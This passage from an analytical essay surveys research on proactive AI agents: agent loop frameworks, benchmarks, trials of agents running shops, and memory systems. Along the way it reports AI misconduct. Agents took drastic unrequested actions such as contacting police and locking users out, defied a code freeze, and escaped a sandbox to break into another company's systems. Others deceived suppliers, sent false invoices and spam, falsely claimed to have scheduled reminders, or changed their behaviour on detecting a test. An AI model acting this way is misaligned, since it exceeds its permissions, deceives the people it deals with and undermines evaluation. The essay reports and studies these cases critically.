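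Anthropic documented another kind of excess in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. In tests, the model had command-line access and a prompt that encouraged it to take initiative. When it found apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, it frequently took drastic action, such as locking them out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a restricted environment and broke into another company's systems. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* cites the incident in a warning about agents that misunderstand their instructions.

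These cases are strong evidence against the claim that AI systems are merely reactive, because they show that agents can choose actions far outside their task, such as contacting the police without being asked. They don't refute the narrowest version of the claim, because a person had started the agent in each case.

Cases of excess initiative are consistent with the claim that AI systems grasp context poorly, because a system that misreads situations will act when it shouldn't as well as miss needs. Replit's agent, for example, showed plenty of initiative but little sign of understanding what a code freeze is for. But such cases don't prove poor understanding, because an agent may know that its user has forbidden something and do it anyway. A better grasp of the situation would not prevent that.

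Kaur and colleagues draw on a model of initiative at work shaped like an inside-out doughnut. The centre contains fixed duties, where employees should follow the rules because mistakes threaten safety or coordination. Initiative is welcome in the surrounding area because people can still correct mistakes there. Anything beyond the outer edge is overreach, which causes conflict even when the employee means well. The model assumes that employees can recognise these boundaries from shared norms and feedback. AI agents may not recognise them, and Kaur and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated estimate of uncertainty won't help if the agent's understanding of the task omits something important.

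The threshold rule has the same weakness, because B and C cover only the consequences the agent has considered. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will estimate the harm from deleting it as close to zero. The rule will then favour deletion, even if the agent calculates correctly.

Current agents sometimes act too little and sometimes too much. The agents in Proactivity-Gym often failed to carry out delegated work, while GPT-4o offered help at nearly every event. Lowering the threshold for acting produces more useful interventions but also more false alarms, and raising it reduces both. To reduce both missed needs and false alarms, an agent has to become better at telling when the user needs help. In the calendar example, if a program caught 90% of the needs and acted on only 5% of the other emails, about half of its interventions would be right, and it would be worth running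 even if each false alarm wasted five minutes.

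## Agent loops and planning as remedies

An agent that misreads a situation may catch the mistake if it looks again, criticises its own work or plans its search before it starts. Developers can build these steps into the harness without changing the model. The third premise of the complaint is that such additions don't fix poor situational understanding or a lack of initiative. Tests of this premise have had mixed results, partly because a loop can help an agent do a task well without helping it recognise which task needs doing.

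### Three ways to organise the work

Researchers published three influential designs, ReAct, Reflexion and ReWOO, between 2022 and 2024. An example from the PROBE test shows how they differ. A finance manager's report for Monday depends on a file that the IT department hasn't converted, and the agent has to find this problem among about 80 documents.

ReAct has the model write a short thought before each tool request in the agent's loop. For example, the model might write that a review is due on Monday and that it should check the report, then search for "valuation report". It uses the results to write its next thought, and repeats this process until it chooses a final action. Most current agents run some version of this loop.

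ReAct mainly addresses failures of perception, because the model can fetch facts that nobody supplied and use each finding to choose the next search. It helps less with failures of comprehension. If the model reads the unanswered IT ticket and mistakes it for a routine delay, its next thought will build on that mistake.

Reflexion lets an agent retry a task after an evaluator scores its complete attempt. If the score is too low, the model criticises the attempt, perhaps for reporting late client feedback that nothing depends on this week. The harness adds this criticism to the context for the next attempt. This could correct a failure of comprehension, provided the evaluator detects it. For a programming task, the evaluator can run the program. In PROBE, Pasternak and colleagues used a language model as the evaluator, and the agent retried until it scored at least 0.8 or ran out of attempts.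 An evaluator that also overlooks the ticket may well give a high score to a fluent account of the wrong problem.

ReWOO makes the whole plan before running any searches. A planner lists the searches and gives each future result a label, such as #E1 or #E2, so that later steps can refer to results that don't exist yet. Workers carry out the steps, and a solver reads all the evidence and draws a conclusion. A plan that covered each of the manager's current priorities would stop the agent from settling on the first plausible problem it finds. But the plan can't respond to surprises. If #E1 contains a ticket number, the plan may have no step for looking it up.

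All three designs need something to start them and an instruction to look for a problem. They also leave open whether the manager would welcome the help.

### Frameworks that scored worse than plain models

Pasternak and colleagues ran all three designs on PROBE. The table compares them with GPT-5 without a framework. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the system listed.

| | Recall | Search (F1) | Identification | Resolution |
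|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Reflexion | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| ReWOO | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, no framework | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Running the frameworks on a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5-mini scored close to GPT-5 on every measure without a framework. Taken at face value, the results show that adding a framework made GPT-5-mini nearly useless.

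However, the plain models received every document in their context window, whereas the frameworks had to retrieve documents with two tools, one that searched for text similar in meaning to a query and one that ran database queries on details about the documents. Pasternak and colleagues think this difference probably caused the drop. They note that all three frameworks had the same tools, so they can be compared fairly with each other but not with the plain models.

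The recall figures support their explanation. Claude Sonnet 4, working without a framework, listed 37% of the relevant documents, the same share as ReAct, yet it scored 0.43 on identifying the problem. Sonnet 4 still had the other 63% in its context window, whereas the ReAct agent may never have opened the documents it left out.

PROBE omits two runs that would have separated the effect of the loop from the effect of retrieval. In one, GPT-5-mini would use the two search tools without any framework, and in the other, the frameworks would receive all the documents. If plain GPT-5-mini also fell to about 0.06 when it had to search, the loop would not be the cause of the drop.

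The identification scores of 0.01 and 0.02 may also slightly understate the frameworks' understanding. All three frameworks did better at choosing and filling in the remedy than at describing the problem, which is odd because choosing a remedy would normally require identifying the problem first. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern without a framework, and Pasternak and colleagues traced it to descriptions that were too generic for the judge. The frameworks' descriptions may have been too generic as well.

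The result still matters for real assistants, because few of them can read everything. PROBE's documents fit into a context window, but years of a manager's email could be many times longer. Such an assistant has to search, and deciding what to search for is a case of the wider frame problem. Pasternak and colleagues point out that agent frameworks usually look for something definite, while PROBE's agents started without a target. A search for "urgent problem" will find messages that contain similar words, but the manager's ticket is an ordinary request for a file conversion, which becomes urgent only in combination with the date of the review.

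The frameworks' age also makes PROBE's results poor evidence about the agents of late 2026. Inventors designed the frameworks for models that needed prompting to reason step by step or use tools, but developers now train models to do both.

### Newer harnesses and more reasoning

Proactivity-Gym offers a better comparison, because Oh and colleagues ran the same models in the current harnesses OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). The models used extended reasoning only in the row marked "extra-high reasoning".

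| Model and harness | Task work | Scheduling | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 41.1 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62.2 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 50.0 | 10.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex, extra-high reasoning | 58.9 | 17.2 | 53.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 25.6 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Claude Code | 29.7 | 2.8 | 45.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, OpenClaw | 18.7 | 0.0 | 35.7 |

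The harness made a large difference to scheduling. Opus 5 handled the competing tasks correctly in 41% of runs with Claude Code and 62% with OpenClaw. For GPT-5.6 Sol, moving from Codex to OpenClaw improved task work almost as much as the highest reasoning effort did, and it improved scheduling by twice as much. These gains count against the strong form of the third premise, because the model was the same in each comparison.

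The gains depended on the model, though. OpenClaw produced better task work and scheduling than the alternative for all four Claude and GPT models. For the five open-weight models, it lowered task work scores by an average of 3.6 points compared with Claude Code, and by 11 points for Gemma 4 12B. OpenClaw's design for everyday assistance may suit the stronger models, but Oh and colleagues did not test which of its features made the difference.

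Neither remedy did much for depth, the share of tasks on which the agent went as far as the user wanted. Switching the four Claude and GPT models to OpenClaw changed depth by between −3.8 and +0.3 points. Extra-high reasoning added 2.7 points for Sol, and the LLM judges' trust ratings rose only from 3.99 to 4.06 out of 5. The agent had the information it needed, since the users stated what they wanted to approve and their earlier replies confirmed it. Sol apparently used the extra reasoning to improve the work rather than to reconsider whether it should be doing that work. The reasoning result comes from one model in one harness, and a prompt telling Sol to check the user's wishes before each action might have changed it.

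A better loop could still help agents avoid omissions. In the detailed marks, Opus 5 averaged 74.7 out of 100 for being correct and basing its work on what it had seen, but 58.1 for producing complete and usable work. Sol averaged 67.0 and 34.9. An agent that checked its draft against a list of requirements before finishing could catch some of these omissions, at least when it knew the requirements.

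### Planning with everything written down

A formal planning problem lists every requirement: the starting state, the available actions, the conditions and effects of each action, and the goal. In one classic example, the task is to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks into a new order. A program can check any proposed plan by carrying it out one step at a time.

In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with LAMA, a conventional planning program, on problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. All three language models did worse when the researchers replaced meaningful names in the problems with meaningless ones, though the drop was smaller than for earlier models in previous tests.

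The drop suggests that the models rely partly on the familiar meanings of the names. That would be a serious flaw in a planning program, but it matters less in an office, where things have their usual names. The main result makes it hard to argue that language models cannot plan, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

This complaint is about deciding which facts belong in the problem, and in formal planning someone has already done this. If the room-booking problem stated that every guest must be able to leave at 3 pm, that one guest can't use stairs and that the lift stops at two, any competent planner would choose a room on the ground floor. The assistants that booked the boardroom failed earlier, because they never put those facts together.

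### Tasks that take people a day or more

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. As the commentator foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR records how long human experts take over various tasks, then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. The horizon measures how long the task takes a human expert, and a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish such a task in one hour.

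A simple curve for the chance of success is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on half of the 27-hour tasks, 80% of those that take 6.75 hours and 90% of those that take three. One failure in ten may be acceptable for a draft that somebody will read, but it's a lot for an agent that acts overnight.

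METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones as models improved. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour on its earlier tasks in March 2025. It estimated that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model can't do a day's work of this kind without keeping to a plan and recovering from mistakes, so agent loops do keep a strong model on course.

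### Why checkable tasks are different

Such tasks suit loops because the agent can find out when it is wrong. Suppose an agent solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. If a program can check the answers, the agent can keep trying until one passes, and five independent attempts will include a correct answer 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Without such a check, the agent has to pick one of the five at random, and its chance of being right stays at 30%.

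Self-criticism falls somewhere between these cases, depending on how well the model judges its own work. A model that rates its own output above better human work, as models did when Epoch AI tested them on its staff's tasks, will gain little from checking whether it has finished. A need that nobody has stated is even harder to catch, because an assistant that never connects the IT ticket with Monday's review gets no error message and may have no reason to try again.

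The same difference affects training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Rewards are easiest to give when a program can assign them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent progress has sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It points out that AI companies have targeted these areas and that answers in them are easy to check automatically, so progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

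METR reported in November that models are also improving on its tasks that are hard to score, and skills learned on checkable work, such as reading error logs carefully, should be useful elsewhere. But progress on checkable tasks may not bring equal progress on the others. Even the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index fell short in Hong's trial of staff work. A longer time horizon is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will perform when nobody has defined the result.

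### Claude's shop

Running a small business is a task of this intermediate kind. The goal, to make money, is clear and easy to score, but the agent has to notice the obstacles itself. Anthropic and Andon Labs tested an agent on this task in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small fridge and some baskets of goods. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices, order stock and talk to customers on the company's Slack.

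Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it started a pre-order service after an employee suggested one, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It charged $3 for a cola that employees could take free from the fridge next to it, and kept charging for it after a customer pointed this out.

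These are mostly failures of comprehension. Claudius had been told about the free cola and had received the customer's $100 offer, but it didn't work out how either would affect the shop's profits. Anthropic attributed the failures to a lack of suitable tools and to training that made the model too accommodating.

In the second phase of the experiment, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), Claudius ran on newer models, Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gained a system for tracking customers and orders, a proper web browser, a tool for setting itself reminders and an inventory that always displayed what each item had cost. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The business grew to three cities, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

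Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. They made prices higher and delivery estimates longer, but more realistic. This is good evidence that a harness can make up for some weaknesses in a model's judgement, but weaker evidence that the agent understood its business better, because people had noticed what Claudius kept getting wrong and written a procedure to prevent it. The trial also can't separate the effects of the procedures, the tools and the newer models from each other, or from the effect of employee customers growing tired of pressing Claudius for discounts.

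Adding a second agent as a supervisor helped much less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. On some nights, the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A Reflexion agent whose critic is a copy of itself has the same problem. An agent that made branded clothing and other goods worked out better, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate job.

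Claudius remained easy to mislead. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of a large onion delivery in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security guard for less than the minimum wage. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* later tested the shop in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Customers trying to trick the shopkeeper are a harsh test, but a human shopkeeper would probably have questioned buying a live fish.

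### A simulated year of vending

The models in Project Vend are now at least a year old. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* provides more recent results, from a simulation. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers by searching the web, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

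| Model | Final balance | When reported (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | November |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | September |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | September |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | September |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | September |

The record has risen by about $822 a month on average. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. So current agents can stay on course through thousands of steps and respond to unannounced setbacks. But Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000, almost four times the best result. That estimate relies on knowledge of how the simulation works and wasn't measured from a human player.

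Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, although the $1,947 difference is smaller than the margin of error given for Opus 5 alone. All three new models also deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. The score doesn't penalise this, so a high balance can come from poor judgement about what a real business owner would allow.

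Fable 5.2's low score may have a different cause. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account that the model realised it was being tested and even recalled details from a paper about the test. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, Fable 5.2 suspected a trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs considers this caution only part of the explanation.

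The suspicion was partly justified, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers. But the model's knowledge of its own circumstances seems to have interfered with its work, which makes the result hard to apply to a real shop. Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2 and first in Epoch's trial of real staff work in the same month.

### Starting a business from nothing

In these trials, somebody had already decided that the agent should run a vending business. Two other trials left the choice of business to the agents. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which a small research company gave seven agents a computer and $300 each, told them to make as much money as possible and left them running for 72 hours. None earned anything. Nearly all of them chose to sleep for most of the time, and one, running on Meta's Muse, slept for more than 40 hours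 in a row. Others did things that no sensible owner would want. An agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent invoices totalling $12,431, including some to strangers for work it hadn't done, and one running on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam.

The agents had a loop, tools, money and a goal, so a lack of opportunity doesn't explain the long sleeps. Sleeping can be sensible for an agent waiting for customers to reply, but 40 hours is more than half the available time.

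Andon Labs ran a stricter version at the end of November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required products that customers couldn't simply get from a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money. Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

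The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* make that ranking look odd. Fable's five businesses made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of about $203 each. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three models. The trial is therefore better evidence that the agents failed to find a profitable idea than that one of them has better judgement than the others. Even that failure is hard to interpret, because few people could build a profitable company in 77 hours, and the trial included no human founders for comparison.

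## Memory as a remedy

A shopkeeper in the second year of business knows which suppliers deliver late, but an agent starts each session with only what its model learned in training and what the harness puts into the context window. Developers add memory to carry knowledge from one session to the next, and the third premise of the complaint is partly about whether this works. Memory could help with the many facts that users mention in passing, though it can't supply a fact that nobody obtained.

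### One fact in four kinds of memory

Suppose that in March, while planning a trip, a user tells an assistant that they pick up their daughter from swimming at five on Thursdays. In May they mention that swimming has moved to Tuesdays. In June they ask the assistant to find an hour late one afternoon to meet a colleague. A good assistant would avoid Tuesday, and developers have four main ways to make the May update available to it in June.

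With a long context window, the harness can put the full text of every earlier session in front of the June request. This loses nothing until the history outgrows the window, and the order of the sessions shows which day is current. But the request doesn't mention swimming, so the model has to connect it with one sentence in hundreds of pages. It also has to process those pages again in every session.

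A searchable store takes less computation to use. The harness cuts old sessions into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a request arrives, the harness converts it the same way and adds the passages with the closest numbers to the context. A search for "an hour with Priya" will probably return old conversations about Priya and nothing about swimming. If it finds the passages about swimming, it may return only the one from March, or both without showing which is newer.

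The developer can instead have a model maintain a short written profile of the user, which the harness includes in every session. By June the profile should contain the line "collects daughter from swimming, Tuesdays at five", so the assistant doesn't have to search for it. However, the model that writes the profile may leave out the remark as too trivial, or shorten it to "busy on Tuesdays", which would lead the assistant to rule out a Tuesday lunch as well.

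Finally, the developer could train the model further on the user's conversations, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The fact then takes up no room in the context window. But two passing remarks are very little to learn from, and training doesn't directly replace an old fact with a new one, so the model may keep answering "Thursday". Nobody can correct the fact by hand in the weights either. Each user would also need their own version of the model, or at least their own additions to it.

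### Recalling a fact and acting on it

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) compares several kinds of written memory on tasks where the agent must act on a remembered fact. For example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one session, but the customer tells the agent not to pay it yet. In the hardest tasks, the amount changes in a later session. The agent must eventually pay the latest amount, which is not in the final session's material, and a program checks whether it did.

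Without memory, the agents never succeeded at tasks that depended on an earlier session. The table shows the range of GPT-4.1 mini's success rates across customer support, IT operations and personal assistance when the fact had changed. The costs are for easier customer-support sessions.

| Kind of memory | Success with a changed fact (%) | Cost per session (no memory = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of earlier sessions | 95–100 | 2.7 |
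| Search | 35–70 | 1.6 |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 70–100 | 2.1 |
| List of facts, updated when they change | 75–100 | 1.4 |
| List of facts plus search | 50–80 | 2.4 |

Adding search to the list of facts made the results worse because the search returned old values that the list had replaced. Agents with the full text handled changes best, but they succeeded only 60% of the time when a customer-support task required several facts at once.

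The search returned the latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Mishra and Mishra describe this as agents ignoring memories they hold. But the search often returned an old value too, so some agents may instead have picked the wrong one. The automatic check also missed some cases where an agent had used the value in a different format. GPT-4.1 mini is a small, dated model, though a brief check with Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern.

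Most memory tests consist only of questions. Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* reports a score of 94.4 for the company's own memory software on LongMemEval, a test of recall from long chats, but warns that independent results can differ widely. The test's successor, *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), is much harder. It has 451 questions about what an agent should have learned from working on a set of customised websites, such as where a control is or how to complete a routine job. A memory system selects evidence from a history of up to about 500 earlier tasks and 115 million tokens, and a separate model answers from that evidence.

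Without the history, the best model answered 14.1% of the questions. The strongest existing search system reached 48.5%. An ordinary coding agent that treated the history as a folder of files and could follow up on what it found reached 69.3%, but took about three minutes per question. A version with added instructions and helper scripts reached 72.5% in about two minutes per question.

The hardest questions concern faults that an experienced colleague would recognise. A newcomer sends a message and a screenshot, and the system has to work out what has gone wrong. Finding the right records was only part of the difficulty. In an oracle run, where the researchers supplied those records, a coding agent with GPT-5.4 mini answered 89.7% of all questions but only 51.7% of the questions about faults.

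LongMemEval-V2 measures whether a system can answer questions from experience, not whether it acts on that experience. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) has 400 tasks in which an agent must fill in a tool request using details it remembers, and *MemoryArena* (2026) links tasks across sessions so that later ones depend on what the agent learned earlier. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo, another recall test, drop to between 40% and 60% on MemoryArena. Memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because MemoryArena includes web navigation and advanced maths, which an agent can fail even if it remembers everything. *Harness the Memory* (2026) found that agents struggled on MemoryArena's linked tasks with every type of memory, but it used Qwen3-8B, a small model.

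### Remembering to act later

The June request at least asks for something that the swimming affects. Remembering a fact is harder when the user makes no request at all. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for the ability to carry out an intention at the right moment without a reminder. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 1,265 tasks. In one, a user in a taxi mentions that their cello is in the boot. The conversation moves on to other things, and when the user later writes "I've arrived", the assistant should mention the cello. For most scenarios, the researchers also asked a direct question about the same conversation, such as where the cello is.

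GPT-4o answered the direct questions correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. But it gave the reminder in over 90% of cases when nothing separated the two remarks, and in under 40% in the longest conversations. The model could still retrieve the fact, so a larger context window would not have helped. Solving a hard maths problem between the two remarks had a similar effect. Qwen3-235B gave the reminder in about 76% of cases after a problem that it solved in roughly 3,000 tokens, but in about 40% after problems that took 50,000.

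The researchers also wrote versions in which the user makes another request at the crucial moment, and others in which the assistant should stay silent because the user has already dealt with the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct responses in shorter conversations.

| | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, plus another request | No reminder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 22.3 | 82.7 |
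| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 68.9 | 27.9 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4.1 with notes always in view | 75.2 | 53.9 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2 | 91.6 | 43.9 |

Searching memory made GPT-4.1 perform worse, because a message such as "I've arrived" has nothing in common with an earlier remark about a cello that a search could match. Notes that stayed in the context helped a lot when the user was also asking for something else, but they led to more needless reminders.

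GPT-5.2 missed very few reminders, and still gave 92.6% of the simple ones when the conversation grew to 40,000 tokens. However, it also gave a reminder in 56% of the cases where the user no longer needed one. Subtracting the rate of needless reminders from the rate of needed ones, as in the selectivity score for the car-wash pairs, gives 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.46 for GPT-4o. The comparison is rough, since only three of the five kinds of task have a version where silence is correct. It suggests that on simple cases the newer model mostly became more likely to give reminders, needed or not, though it also became much better at handling distraction. Under the threshold rule, giving more reminders may be sensible, because a missed reminder can lead to a loss as serious as a cello, while a needless one wastes only a second.

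The user's wording also affected performance. GPT-4.1's score on tasks like the cello one rose from 57.4% to 100% when the user also asked to be warned if they forgot. A model can therefore keep track of an intention once someone has labelled it as one.

Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, designed a memory for such intentions. Suppose a user wants the assistant to share some slides once a manager approves them. The system stores the goal, the condition, whether to act once or repeatedly, and the supporting messages. It then checks new events against this record. If the manager asks for revisions, the system keeps waiting. Once the manager approves, it sends the slides and deletes the record so that they don't go out twice.

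On PM-Bench, a test of delayed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on 43% of intentions without memory, 60% with search and 70% with the intention store, which also lowered its false-alarm rate from 22.5% without memory to 10%. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, ordinary search raised the false-alarm rate from 57.5% to 75%, while the intention store cut it to 7.5%. A search can bring up the slides whenever anyone discusses them, and Bei and colleagues stress that a related remark may call for waiting rather than acting. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) leaves the bookkeeping to ordinary program code, and with that help small models beat the best published result for a large one.

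These are real gains from software around an unchanged model, which counts against the third premise. But the store works only if the model recognises that a remark will matter later, and "the cello is in the boot" isn't worded as an intention.

### Profiles built by watching

A user may never mention the swimming, even though it appears in their calendar and messages. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, tried to collect such facts by observing what people do on their computers. Their general user model is a list of statements about a person, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system might record with full confidence that a friend has invited the user, and with 0.4 confidence that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. When new evidence arrives, the system retrieves similar statements and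 revises them. Each statement also ages at its own rate, because "is debugging a memory leak" goes out of date sooner than "is a doctoral student".

In a first study, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails and judged some of the resulting statements. They rated 76% as accurate, including all those with the highest confidence scores. For one participant, the system had treated a phishing email as evidence of the participant's interests. Versions without the retrieval or revision steps were about as accurate, so these steps mainly improved the confidence scores and made participants prefer the results.

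The researchers assessed the confidence scores with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, which they describe as well calibrated. It would have scored only slightly worse, 0.18, by giving every statement a confidence of 0.76.

Five other people then used Gumbo, an assistant built on the model, for five days. It watched their screens for a day before it began making suggestions and carrying some of them out. They rated 79% of the statements as accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, no better than the 0.25 a system would get by always stating 50%. The system was mostly underconfident about true statements. This is safer than overconfidence, but an assistant that applied the threshold rule to such scores would stay silent too often.

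Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. One person received a moving plan that accounted for their budget, their roommate and the date, although half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. Another 21% of suggestions were on the right track but poorly executed. For example, Gumbo told one participant it had scheduled reminders when it had no access to notifications. Many of the weaker suggestions concerned something the participant was finishing or had already finished.

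Two of the five participants wanted to keep the system afterwards. All five knew the researchers or had a mutual acquaintance, and one said they would never have installed it otherwise, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the public would react. The failures in execution are probably the most dated part of the result, since the study used open models from 2024 and early 2025. The usefulness ratings are still among the few in this field from people judging help with their own lives.

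### Preparing between requests

An assistant with a memory has something to work on while the user is away. Oh and colleagues' proposal to use idle computing power depends on this. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, tested a simple version with maths problems. They gave models the background first, such as how many toys a child has, and the question later. Before the question arrived, the models guessed what it might be, worked out useful quantities and added them to a rewritten background, which they then used to answer the question. After this preparation, most of the models needed about a fifth as many tokens at question time to reach the same accuracy.

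Whether this saves money depends on how many questions follow. Suppose, in an invented example, that a question takes 1,000 tokens to answer, or 200 after a preparation that used 20,000. Lin and colleagues assume that a token costs ten times as much while a user is waiting, because fast answers need more expensive computing. If a preparation token costs one unit, a single question costs 10,000 units without preparation and 22,000 with it. With ten questions about the same material, preparation lowers the average cost per question to 4,000 units, 2.5 times cheaper than without it. Lin and colleagues also measured a saving of up to 2.5 times with ten questions per problem. If tokens always cost the same, preparation would more than double the cost even with ten questions.

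Preparation doesn't help when the question has little to do with it. The gains were largest for questions that were easy to predict from the background. On the school-level problems and a coding task, preparation made the results slightly worse when the model could use many tokens to answer, perhaps because the extra material was distracting.

Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to conversations in *Anticipate and Learn*. After a user schedules a project review, their system, ProAct, might predict that the user will want slides or a summary of the risks. It scores each predicted need on its relevance, its timeliness, how much ProAct has yet to learn about it and how much an answer would add to ProAct's memory. It researches only the needs that score above a cut-off. It can then deliver the result immediately, save it for a later reply or store it without telling the user.

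The test of ProAct used 200 invented scenarios, each with a simulated user who has a list of needs and skips any that the assistant has already covered. In one, a new employee asks how much the company adds to a retirement account and will later ask how to enrol, unless the assistant has already explained it. The table shows averages per scenario.

| | Turns to cover all essential needs | Predictable needs anticipated (%) | Extra tokens |
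|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that only reacts | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Research without predicting needs | 8.0 | 0 | 69,800 |
| ProAct | 6.9 | 43 | 111,800 |

ProAct needed 14.8% fewer turns than the reactive assistant, and the user asked 11.7% fewer questions. Undirected research used nearly 70,000 tokens to save less than 1% of the turns, so idle computing helps little unless the system can predict what the user will want. Even with predictions, raising the limit from four searches to 16 let ProAct anticipate more needs, but the number of turns levelled off.

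It isn't clear that anticipation produced most of the saving. Hu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with the decision procedure from Lu and colleagues' study. This set-up anticipated only 2% of the predictable needs but finished in 7.1 turns, nearly as few as ProAct. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. The scenarios were also designed so that needs follow from one another, whereas real users change the subject.

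### Learning on the job

In nearly all of this work, the model's weights stay the same. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in June 2025 that this is the main reason companies struggle to get humanlike work out of language models. In Patel's view, people are valuable less for their intelligence than for their ability to build context, examine their failures and improve with practice. A user can teach a model only by rewriting its instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one longer written instructions, a method that would not teach anyone to play, however good the instructions became.

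Patel grants that a model can pick up a writer's preferences within a session, but says it loses them when the session ends. Session summaries preserve too little. Claude Code, for example, would undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel because its summary left out the reason for it. Patel also doubts that training can solve this, since human editors improve without anyone building a special training exercise for each part of their job. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

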